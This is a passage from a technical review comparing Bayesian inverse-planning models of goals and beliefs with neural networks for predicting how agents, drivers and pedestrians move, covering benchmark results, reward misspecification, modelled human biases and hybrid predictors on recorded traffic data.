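Averaged over the nine rows, the best original network scored 73%, the video transformer 78%, IRENE 79% and the Bayesian model 98%. The transformer and IRENE each closed about a fifth of the gap between the best original network and the Bayesian model. The transformer closed almost two-thirds of the gap on preferences, where IRENE made no progress. IRENE closed about half of it for new agents and for wandering agents, where the transformer made no progress. Taking the better of their two scores in each row gives an average of 89%, still below the Bayesian model.

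The comparison with the Bayesian model is approximate because the networks' surprise is measured as their largest prediction error. Bortoletto and colleagues left the Bayesian model out of their comparison for this reason and because it makes strong assumptions.

Both later networks trained on the same episodes as the original ones, so their gains came from how they process the episodes. Adding relevant episodes did not always help. IRENE's preference score was nearly the same with or without the preference episodes in its training. When Bortoletto and colleagues left out the key-and-lock episodes, its score on trials with a harmless green barrier rose from 52% to 93%. They suggest that a network that hasn't learned about barriers predicts a straight path to the object, which happens to be correct in those trials.

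IRENE's performance also depended on details of its design. A version whose graph contained only directional relations between adjacent items scored 98% on new agents but 32% on old detours.

The transformer's predictions in the key-and-lock task were often wrong even when it ranked the outcomes correctly. It usually predicted that the key would disappear at the agent's first step, before the agent had reached it. In the training episodes, the key was always next to the agent.

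A model can score perfectly on this benchmark and still differ from babies. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds. The infants looked longer when an agent switched to a new object or took a needless detour. Their looking times showed no clear difference on the tasks with a new agent or a walled-off object. According to Hein and Diepold, the infants, like the transformer, also expected efficient movement from agents that had wandered before. This expectation would lead to poor predictions of an agent that keeps wandering.

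More varied training can greatly improve performance. In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues changed what an agent knows instead of where the walls are. Two treats of different sizes go into boxes and may later move, sometimes while a wall blocks a competitor's view. A network then has to choose the best treat that the competitor won't take. A network with no parts designed for reasoning about minds was right at least 97% of the time after training on every combination of true, false and missing beliefs. Another, trained only on the cases with no competitor and those in which the competitor knew where both treats were, did poorly when the competitor was uninformed or misinformed.

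Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, have far more varied training than any of these networks. Researchers do not seem to have published these models' scores on *AGENT* or the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and results on related tests are mixed. *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 300 experiments based on real-world scenes and classic cognitive tasks. The models did well at understanding intentions but worse at taking another person's visual perspective, and larger models were no better at perspective-taking.

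*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) used text instead. It varied a character's costs, desires and beliefs, asked GPT-4o whether the character would go to a box or a basket, and compared the answers with a model of human reasoning. The results were unfavorable to GPT-4o, as the title indicates, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### What the planners had from the start

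Access to exact scene descriptions explains little of the planners' lead. ToMnet-G received the same descriptions as BIPaCK, and IRENE also had them but performed at chance on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report similar performance from a version of their model that infers the scene from 3D observations.

Built-in physics probably matters more on *AGENT*. BIPaCK could simulate a ramp or a gap, whereas ToMnet-G had to learn about them from 1,920 training trials. The original ToMnet had far more training data for much simpler scenes. Shu and colleagues did not test a network with access to a physics engine, so their results can't separate the benefit of assuming that agents have goals from the benefit of knowing how obstacles work.

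Physics matters little in the preference trials, where the predictor mainly has to identify which object the agent wants. The networks' failures there are therefore better evidence that they had not inferred a goal. But these trials also require little planning, since a predictor could get most of them right by remembering which object the agent had chosen and predicting a rough path toward it. The efficiency trials do require predicting a new route, and on those the networks often did as well as the planners if their training had covered similar routes.

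The Bayesian model also had information about the tests that the networks lacked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its classifier on 220 synthetic episodes that resembled the test episodes and included implausible behavior, which the benchmark's training set does not contain. The classifier has only six adjustable numbers, so the tuning can hardly explain the whole difference between 48% and 99.7% on preferences.

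The comparison on *AGENT* comes from a single team, which built the benchmark and both predictors. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on the benchmark, but found no published model code and had great difficulty reproducing the method from the paper. As of 2023, they knew of no other paper with results on *AGENT*.

Building a planner for each kind of scene also takes work, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the main limitation of their approach. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses a language model to write the possible goals, the action costs and the agent's level of rationality for an inverse planner. This could save much of the work, but the resulting model still assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal.

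The simulated agents suit BIPaCK's assumption that agents want objects and avoid effort, because the agents in the expected videos do exactly this. Shu and colleagues gave each agent random preferences among objects and moved it along hand-written routes, so BIPaCK was not just predicting the output of its own planner. The wandering agents in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are a partial exception, though they too end up at an object, and the Bayesian model handled them well because it estimates each agent's efficiency. Neither benchmark includes agents that follow a habit or a fixed script, so assuming that every agent has a goal does not lower an inverse planner's score on these tests.

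## When the assumptions about rationality and belief are wrong

The agents in both benchmarks mostly knew their surroundings and planned sensibly, as inverse planning assumes, but people often do neither. In the earlier two-object example, where A cost 3 and B cost 1, the observer predicted a 0.79 probability that the agent would take A again, or 0.24 if the cost of A rose to 6. Suppose the cost has risen but the agent doesn't know. The agent will choose as if nothing had changed, so the right prediction is still 0.79, but an observer who assumes the agent knows will predict 0.24.

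The mistake can then lead the observer to infer the wrong goal. In this example, the fourth hypothesis, in which A is worth 12 and B is worth 2, is included, and all four hypotheses start equally likely. After its first choice, the agent takes A three more times without noticing that A now costs 6. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the cost concludes that it must value A very highly, and gives the fourth hypothesis a probability of 0.98. An observer who allows for the agent's ignorance gives that hypothesis 0.62. When the agent notices the cost, the first observer predicts that it will take A with probability 0.98, and the second predicts 0.72. If A is worth 6 and B is worth 2, the true probability is 0.27. Both predictions are too high, but the first observer's prediction started at 0.61, and the extra observations made it much worse.

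A wrong β can cause similar prediction errors. Suppose the agent's β is 2, the observer assumes it is 1, and A is worth 4 more than B to the agent. At the original costs, the agent takes A 98% of the time. An observer who has seen enough choices to know this figure exactly will infer that A is worth 6 more than B. At a cost of 6, the observer then predicts A with probability 0.73, but the agent takes it with probability 0.12.

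This error arises because the observer holds the costs fixed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong β is otherwise equivalent to rescaling the reward, so an observer who also inferred the costs would get only the scale wrong.

### From a small error in the model to an error in the reward

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes how the agent really decides. Every model of a person is misspecified to some degree, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can, but that under certain conditions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward.

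The unfavorable result holds for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions. In every case, a person's behavior could be arbitrarily close to the model while their true reward is far from the inferred one. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The person follows the Boltzmann model unless θ is below 0.001, in which case the numbers in one very narrow band get a billion times their usual weight. If this band is near 1, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model and sees one pick from the band infers a high θ, although a θ below 0.001 would explain the pick far better.

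Such a person is contrived, because the bias affects exactly the action that the observer happened to record. The favorable result excludes these cases by requiring the log probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise cannot make it attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The expected error then satisfies

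E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)]

where θ* and π* are the person's true reward parameters and policy, θ̂ and π̂ are the inferred parameters and the assumed policy, and c measures how strong the concavity is. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for a person with false beliefs about the transition function. If those beliefs differ from the model's by at most Δ in total probability, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. This bound can be so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, a Δ of 0.1 gives a bound of 100.

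Their experiments were more reassuring. They simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping, were too short-sighted or were still learning a task. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and treated it as the true human policy. In every case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the true one. But they had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the location of the landing pad, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

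*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. It works out exactly which departures from a model keep the error below a chosen threshold. Hong and colleagues' optimism depends on the concavity condition and on the data identifying a single reward, but behavior in one environment is often consistent with more than one.

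Even an accurate reward does not guarantee good predictions in a new environment. Some environments greatly magnify a small difference between rewards, so performance cannot be bounded without knowing the new environment. For this reason, Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards.

### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues studied how wrong assumptions affect a robot car that relies on the predictions. In their simulation, the robot starts ahead of a human driver in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and trucks block the middle and right lanes further on. Its best option is to merge into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If the robot doesn't predict that the human will slow down, it waits for the human to pass and loses time.

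The theory-of-mind model assumes that the driver maximizes a weighted sum of features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars, and that the driver knows the robot's plan. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights. The alternative, a black-box neural network, predicts the driver's next moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models were first trained on data from a human driving alone.

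In the first experiment, the simulated driver fitted the theory-of-mind assumptions perfectly. The robot using that model could merge in front before it had any data on how the two cars interact, because the assumption that drivers avoid collisions was built into the model. The network's early predictions hardly depended on the robot's plan, so the robot using it let the human pass. Training the network on data from a robot driving at constant speed did not help, because the human rarely had to react strongly to that robot. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either, because it never tried to merge in front and so never recorded a driver making room. The network matched the theory-of-mind model only when trained on data from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed roughly ten times as much data. A model-free learner, which makes no predictions about the driver,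 used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways. One driver had blind spots, another swerved at the slightest sign of a merge, and a third planned one step ahead instead of five. Others had different preferences about distance, had weaker control of the car, disliked having cars in their blind spots, or stopped in panic when a car came close behind. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot. At first, the theory-of-mind model did better than the network with all eight. With more data, the network caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

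Part of this success came from the wrong predictions mentioned earlier. The model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front of him. Given how he actually reacted, merging was a poor choice over the few steps the robot planned ahead, but it brought more reward over the whole drive. Several other changes made the driver slower, so merging was easy.

The researchers also trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones. The theory-of-mind model did better with the short-sighted, weakly controlled, panicking, aggressive and partly blind drivers. With the driver who swerved and the one who disliked cars in blind spots, both models did about as well as before.

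All these scores measure the robot's reward rather than the accuracy of its predictions. The drivers are invented, and most of them still maximize something close to the assumed reward. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to do better on average once they have enough data. Their results show that a wrong model of goals can be useful when data are scarce, but not that it predicts well.

### Building known mistakes into the planner

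*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides attempts to reduce misspecification into adding detail to the model by hand and learning the model from data. Adding detail by hand works best if the observer knows what kind of mistake the agent makes.

One common mistake concerns the effects of actions. People tend to underestimate inertia, for example, so someone steering an unfamiliar vehicle may overshoot the place they were aiming for. An observer who assumes that the driver understands the vehicle will infer the wrong destination. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the Boltzmann planner but replace the true transition function with the person's own idea of it, T̂:

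Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

One method records a person's actions on tasks with known rewards, finds the T̂ (the person's beliefs about what each action does) that makes those actions most probable, and then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks. A single task would not be enough, because the person might believe that every button leads to that task's target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out.

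In one simulation, the user had mixed up the buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the user's reward when it assumed they knew the real controls, but succeeded when it used the inferred T̂. A method that estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the method that used the inferred T̂.

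Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and a slower version of the game's physics best explained their actions. A program then worked out where each player expected a button press to take the spacecraft and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed less. This supports the inferred beliefs, although the program also cut the average speed by 30%, which might have helped on its own. The study did not test predictions of what the players would do in a new game, and the method assumes that their beliefs stay fixed while they play.

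*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models other mistakes, such as procrastination and giving in to temptation, with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent prefers the $100. If the same rewards are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent prefers the $110. A naive agent doesn't foresee that it will change its mind when the day comes, while a sophisticated agent does.

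In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store, and ends up eating donuts. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the store. Alice's path isn't efficient whether she prefers donuts or the cafe, so a model that assumes ordinary planning has to treat it as noise. Evans and colleagues' model infers preferences, beliefs and the type of planning together. For an agent that went to the donut store on two trips and made Beth's detour to the cafe on a third, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. An agent with that preference should go to the cafe on a new street with no donut store along the way, even though it has mostly eaten donuts. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistent preferences infers that the agent prefers donuts and makes vague predictions, because it has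 to explain the detour as noise.

When 50 people saw the same trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to one half, so the three trips are weak evidence of what the agent likes. Ignorance can also explain the same behavior as temptation. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she may have wanted noodles and not known that it was closed. Telling her it was closed would then change her route, but not if she was avoiding donuts.

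A mistake can make behavior more informative if the observer knows the agent is prone to it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with two rewards in reach. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from its path. An overly optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so its path shows which one that is.

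### Learning the mistakes from data

No one has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Because an observer cannot infer both the planner and the reward from behavior alone, they assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some environments or that the agent is close to optimal.

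Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the steps of a planning algorithm. They trained it on 8,000 policies of simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with rewards in seven squares. The table covers two of their 12 kinds of agent, an optimal one and a noisy one that follows the Boltzmann rule. "Reward" is what an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. "Actions" is the percentage of the agent's actions predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

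| Observer's planner | Reward, optimal agent | Actions, optimal agent | Reward, noisy agent | Actions, noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 24.2 |
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 87.3 | 61.3 | 8.5 | 56.7 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann agent | 73.9 | 59.8 | 90.7 | 60.5 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9 | 62.0 | 91.4 | 60.9 |
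| Network learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 88.5 | 63.6 | 91.3 | 60.8 |
| Network learned with the rewards, starting from scratch | 2.6 | 72.4 | 2.6 | 67.1 |

Learning the planner from known rewards worked better than assuming the wrong one. Averaged over all 12 agents, the network that learned the planner recovered 89.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 79.7% for the network that assumed a Boltzmann agent and 67.0% for the one that assumed an optimal agent. But the exact algorithm recovered at least 96% for four of the five agents that were biased but not noisy. For those agents, using an imprecise network lost more reward than ignoring the bias.

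The columns for actions are more relevant to prediction, and the ranking there is almost the opposite. The network that started from scratch recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted actions best. Its inferred reward only had to work with its learned planner, and together they worked as a direct model of behavior. The exact algorithm recovered nearly all of the optimal agent's reward but predicted only about a quarter of its actions. One possible reason is that several moves are often equally good in these grids. A network can learn which of them an agent tends to choose, but knowing the goal does not help with this. Observers can therefore predict behavior after the walls change without having identified the goal, at least in grids similar to those in the training data.

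### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

A robot near a person can detect that its predictions are failing, though it has no time to work out which bias caused an unexpected move. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) interpret β as a measure of how well the model currently describes the person. When the person acts unexpectedly, the robot lowers its estimate of β, its predictions spread out, and it gives the person more room. They demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a walking person.

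*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) estimates β and the goal together and allows both to change over time. After an action a in state s, the probability of each combination becomes

P_new(β, g) ∝ π(a | s, β, g) × P_old(β, g)

If β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1 for the rat that can only step toward the food or away from it, the observer first predicts a step toward the food with probability 0.72. After the rat takes three steps away, the probability that β is 0.1 rises to 0.98, and the predicted probability of a step toward the food falls to 0.56.

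That prediction is safer, but it isn't good. If the rat keeps walking away, a tally of its steps will soon predict another step away. This observer can never predict that, because even with a β of 0 it assumes only that the rat moves at random. Lower confidence keeps a robot from relying on a wrong model, but it doesn't help the robot predict what the person will do instead.

If the observer suspects that the agent holds a particular false belief, inferring that belief directly can be better. After each action a person takes, the robot in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) updates the probability that the person is aware of the danger, rather than assuming that they are.

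Direct models can use the same safeguard. *Driving is a Game* (2025) adds a Bayesian estimate of confidence to a neural network that predicts traffic, on the reasoning that a predictor that has recently made many errors will probably make more. This made the planned driving safer, especially during lane changes.

### Expecting people to repeat their mistakes

Confidence-based methods treat an unexpected action as noise, but people tend to deviate in consistent ways. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model that is given this person's goal predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first.

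Their alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. This is the prior, and the observer updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. In a simplified version, suppose that the walker has a habit, which is route B with probability 0.88 and route A with probability 0.12, and follows it 90% of the time. After four days on route A, the observer is almost certain that A is the habit and predicts it with probability 0.90. The ordinary Boltzmann model would still say 0.12.

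With many states, there are too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that turns random numbers into varied but mostly good policies, then train a second network to predict the next action of an agent following one of these policies. If the reward is known, neither step needs human data.

The researchers tested the method on recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked in three kitchen layouts. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy-based model had only a single game of less than three minutes from which to learn about each player, but it did nearly as well as behavior cloning, which had trained on other people's games. The researchers gave the model the players' reward in this test, and it would fail for people whose behavior is far from optimal. They also computed a separate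 prior for each kitchen, so the experiment did not test whether a player's habits in one kitchen help predict that player's actions in another.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) goes further by training a separate policy for each goal to imitate demonstrations. It then picks the goal whose policy best matches the start of a new path. In the paper's example, a person always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work, but an observer who assumes only that they take efficient routes can't rule out the store.

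In a grid version with two goals, GRAIL recognized the goal perfectly from the first 20–40% of the path, while a baseline that learned an optimal policy for each goal had an F1 score of 0.3–0.5. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, with a maximum of 1.) The baseline's low score probably exaggerates how hard the task is for inverse planning. Agents heading for the northern goal always started north, which an efficient agent heading for the southern goal would not do, so a good inverse planner should have recognized at least those paths.

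GRAIL's gains were about 0.1–0.3 when the agents made needless turns, and up to 0.4 for a simulated robot arm with noisy movements. When agents took optimal paths in the grid, the baseline often did slightly better with two or four possible goals. GRAIL can recognize only the goals on its list, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test it in new environments. Its learned policies could well fail if a wall moved, but an observer could still use them to recognize the goal in a familiar place and then plan toward it in the new one.

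### When assuming less is safer

A direct model is safer when an agent's mistakes are stable and the new situation resembles the recorded ones. It doesn't require a theory of why people crash the lander or walk through the park, because those mistakes are in its data. In the two-object example, a model that left out costs and predicted the same choices as before would have been right until the agent noticed the new cost.

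Direct models can make the same error as an inverse planner that overestimates what an agent knows. Suppose a network was trained on many agents like this one, all of which knew the current costs. If its input includes the new cost of A, it will predict A with probability 0.24 for an agent that hasn't noticed the change. Michelson and colleagues' network, which was trained only on cases with an informed competitor or no competitor, likewise did poorly when a competitor had missed a swap. A network can avoid this error only if its training data include agents with outdated information and its input indicates what each agent has seen.

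## Recorded drivers and pedestrians in unfamiliar scenes

Simulated drivers, such as those in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, make only the mistakes that a researcher thought of. People in recordings of real traffic have goals, habits and false beliefs that no researcher chose, so recordings are a fairer test of both approaches.

Researchers used planners to predict recorded movement before neural networks dominated the field. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to people on foot. *Activity Forecasting* (Kitani and colleagues, 2012) applied a similar method to surveillance video, using a computer-vision system to label parts of the scene, such as pavement and grass. As with the driving model described earlier, the learned costs, such as how strongly people avoid obstacles, can be used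 in any scene with the same features.

That does not show that a planner predicts better than a neural network would. When Sun and colleagues published their comparison of the two under distribution shift in 2021, they knew of no earlier one.

### A planner and a network on the same roads

The recordings come from INTERACTION, a collection of drone footage of traffic in four countries. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. It also receives the movements of nearby cars as input.

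The planner looks for the path with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of features. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights from the training drivers' behavior. The features measure how far the car departs from the speed limit, how sharply it accelerates, how close it comes to other cars, how much its following distance differs from that of a standard traffic model, and how far it is from a short-term goal. This goal is the next stop sign if the car could reach it within the predicted period, and otherwise the point the car would reach at the speed limit. Because the goal follows this fixed rule and the weights describe drivers in general, the planner does not infer what a particular driver wants.

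The table gives the average displacement error in meters for the three tests. "Familiar" means held-out cases like those in the training data.

| Test | Network, familiar | Network, changed | Planner, familiar | Planner, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New roundabout exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Noisy positions | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The network was more accurate than the planner in every familiar case but less accurate in every changed one. Its error grew by a factor of 5.6 on new exits and 4.6 on new maps, while the planner's grew by factors of 1.1 and 1.3.

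The network's error was smaller on new maps than on new exits, although a new map seems like the bigger change. One likely reason is that the network had more, and more varied, training data for the new-map test. It trained on 39,764 examples covering every exit of the roundabout for that test, but on only 1,948 examples for the new-exit test, all of cars leaving by the same lane. The two tests used different roads, so this is only weak evidence that more varied training would have narrowed the gap.

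On new exits, the network sometimes wrongly predicted a sharp turn toward the exit it had trained on, or a path straight through an obstacle. On new maps, some of its predicted paths left the road. Even on familiar roads, it sometimes predicted that a car waiting at a stop sign or in a queue would move forward. Such waiting was rare in the data.

The planner handled stop signs correctly because its goal rule includes stopping at them. It failed when the route in the data was wrong, because it follows that route regardless of what the car has been doing. It also produced some unnatural movements, either because the features left out something drivers care about or because the search for the best path got stuck on a poor one.

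In the noise test, Sun and colleagues added random errors to the observed positions, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Small errors in successive positions can look like large changes in speed or direction. The noise also caused errors in the planner's predictions, and in one example it predicted a car moving much more slowly than the real one. But the planner's fixed route and its penalty for departing from the speed limit kept its errors small, while the network's predictions again missed the route or left the road.

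This test produced the most dramatic number in the study, but it is the least relevant to new environments because the roads and drivers stayed the same. The network's error here is also the easiest to fix. Sun and colleagues did not try training a network on noisy positions, and altering the training data can help a great deal, as it did for Schöller and colleagues' pedestrian networks.

A more serious limitation of the results for new exits and new maps is that both predictors received the car's true route, so neither had to work out where the driver was going. The network often ignored the route, and predicting the wrong exit was one of its typical mistakes. The planner could not make this mistake because its design forced it to use the route. A network restricted to positions along the given route might have done nearly as well as the planner, but the study did not test one. Sun and colleagues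 also acknowledge that their LSTM was a basic design based on a model from 2016.

### Switching between the two

Since each predictor was better in different conditions, Sun and colleagues combined them. Their hybrid uses the network by default and switches to the planner when there are signs that the network's prediction is wrong. They tried four ways to detect this:

- They trained five copies of the network from different random starting points and switched when the copies disagreed about where the car would end up.
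- They trained another network to tell real recordings from artificial ones, and switched when it judged that the car's recent movement did not look like the training data.
- They trained a classifier to recognize bad predictions. Its examples of bad predictions were those with errors more than two standard deviations above the average on the training data.
- They waited to see what the driver did, and switched if it differed too much from the prediction.

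The table gives the average displacement error on the changed cases. Sun and colleagues did not report the second method for new maps.

| Predictor | New exits | New maps | Noisy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planner alone | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch if copies disagree | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch if movement looks unfamiliar | 0.91 | – | 1.46 |
| Switch if prediction looks bad | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
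| Switch after watching 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Switch after watching 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

On familiar cases, none of these methods raised the network's error by more than 0.04 meters. Waiting 30 steps always led to the right decision, but it is not a usable method because the whole predicted period is over by then. The 30-step results only show how well a perfect switch would perform.

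The classifier was the best of the practical methods. It was trained only on familiar roads, but the network had made enough bad predictions there, such as paths that left the road or ran a stop sign, for the classifier to learn to recognize them. The copies of the network were less useful because they often made the same wrong prediction.

With the classifier, the hybrid did better than the planner alone on new exits and new maps, so the network must still have been the better predictor for a good share of the cars. Its high average error came largely from some very bad predictions. With noisy positions, the hybrid only matched the planner, so the network had little to contribute.

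### Do the predictions look like human driving?

Average error may not show whether the predicted cars behave like cars driven by people. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) checked this for three models, using recordings from two American highways, US101 and the more congested I80. Each model used three seconds of a car's movement to predict the next five.

One model is an LSTM that also processes the positions of surrounding cars. Another is a Bayesian inverse planner that ignores all other cars and uses the map to list possible goals, such as staying in the lane, changing lanes or leaving the highway. Unlike the planner in the roundabout study, it has to infer each driver's goal. The third model combines inverse planning, which estimates goals, with neural networks, which turn those goals into paths. It also checks whether the predicted paths collide.

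The table gives the root mean square error in meters, which penalizes large errors more than average displacement error does.

| Seconds ahead | Network | Inverse planner | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.81 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 4.49 | 6.21 | 5.62 |

The researchers trained and tested all three models on the same two highways, so this is another case of a network doing best on familiar roads. They point out that the inverse planner could be used on other roads without new training data, but they did not test it there.

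They then looked at what happens when a car joins the highway. Let d be a car's distance from the merging point and v its speed, with subscripts h for the car already on the highway and m for the one that is merging. The merging car's lead, in seconds, is

lead = d_h / v_h − d_m / v_m

In the recordings, a car with a clear lead always went first. All three models reproduced this almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 on both highways. This is weak evidence that they capture interaction, because the inverse planner did as well as the others without any information about the other car. A model can apparently get the order right just by predicting each car's speed.

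Courtesy lane changes, in which a highway driver moves over to make room for a merging car, are a harder test. They may occur when the two cars would reach the merging point within a second of each other. When the researchers looked back five seconds before the merge, drivers on US101 changed lanes significantly more often in such conflicts than otherwise (p = 0.037). None of the models showed a significant difference. However, the researchers compared five time windows on each of two highways, and this was the only significant result they reported for human drivers. One such result in ten could easily be chance, so the models may not be wrong to show no difference.

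The network had the lowest error, but it predicted fewer lane changes than the highway drivers made, and fewer than either of the other models predicted. On I80, the inverse planner instead gave too much probability to lane changes on the open highway.

All three models also predicted more near-collisions (one car coming within 0.3 meters of another) than occurred. The network did particularly badly on the congested highway near the merging lane. Overall, assuming that drivers have goals did not make the predictions consistently more human-like.

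### How much a pedestrian's past reveals

In Schöller and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar places, the constant velocity formula predicted pedestrians' movements better than the networks did. The formula has no destination, although inferring destinations might seem more valuable for pedestrians because they can turn at any moment. The researchers also investigated what the networks had gained from their extra information.

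Two networks did as well when given only a pedestrian's latest movement (average errors of 0.41 and 0.40 meters) as when given all 3.2 seconds of the recorded path (0.42 and 0.41 meters). Adding the past movements of the 12 nearest people made the errors larger. Even giving the networks those people's true future positions did not help on average.

These findings count against inverse planning over such short periods, because it infers a destination from the same few seconds of walking. If the earlier steps add no information to the latest one, they are little help in predicting where the person will turn. Schöller and colleagues did not test a planner, though, and their networks had no map. A planner given the locations of doors and walls could predict some turns that the pedestrian's movement doesn't reveal.

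They also tested a version of the formula that makes 20 predictions, each with a random change of direction, and scored only the best one. Its average error was 0.28 meters, compared with 0.32 and 0.54 for two networks scored the same way. Scoring only the best of several predictions is standard in this field, and it rewards a predictor for covering many possibilities even if it cannot identify the likely ones.

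Assuming that a car keeps a constant velocity can predict its path more accurately than a large network does, even though Schöller and colleagues expected vehicles to be more predictable from their surroundings than pedestrians, because roads constrain them. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested MTR, a leading network that predicts where a car might be heading before it predicts the path. (A later section covers networks of this type.) They trained it on recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and tested it on Argoverse, another collection of city driving. The closest of its six predicted paths was wrong by 6.85 meters on average over eight seconds, while the single constant-velocity prediction was wrong by 3.27 meters. An MTR network trained on Argoverse had an error of 0.41 meters.

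In the other direction, from Argoverse to Waymo, the network's error was 5.03 meters, compared with 6.57 meters for constant velocity. Li and colleagues propose a switching hybrid that falls back on constant velocity instead of a planner. A learned router chooses between the network's prediction and the constant-velocity prediction, which lowered the error to 3.05 meters on Argoverse and 4.41 meters on Waymo.

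*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later compared nine methods on data from unfamiliar cities. The hybrid came last both times, with errors of 3.66 and 3.12 meters, while MTR on its own had errors of 1.36 and 0.79 meters. Scoring may explain some of this gap, because the figures suggest that the hybrid was scored on only one path per car and the other networks on the best of six. The results still show that a fallback's usefulness depends on the rule for choosing it. They also suggest that Li and colleagues' error of 6.85 meters is not typical of MTR on new data.

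### Larger networks and more varied data

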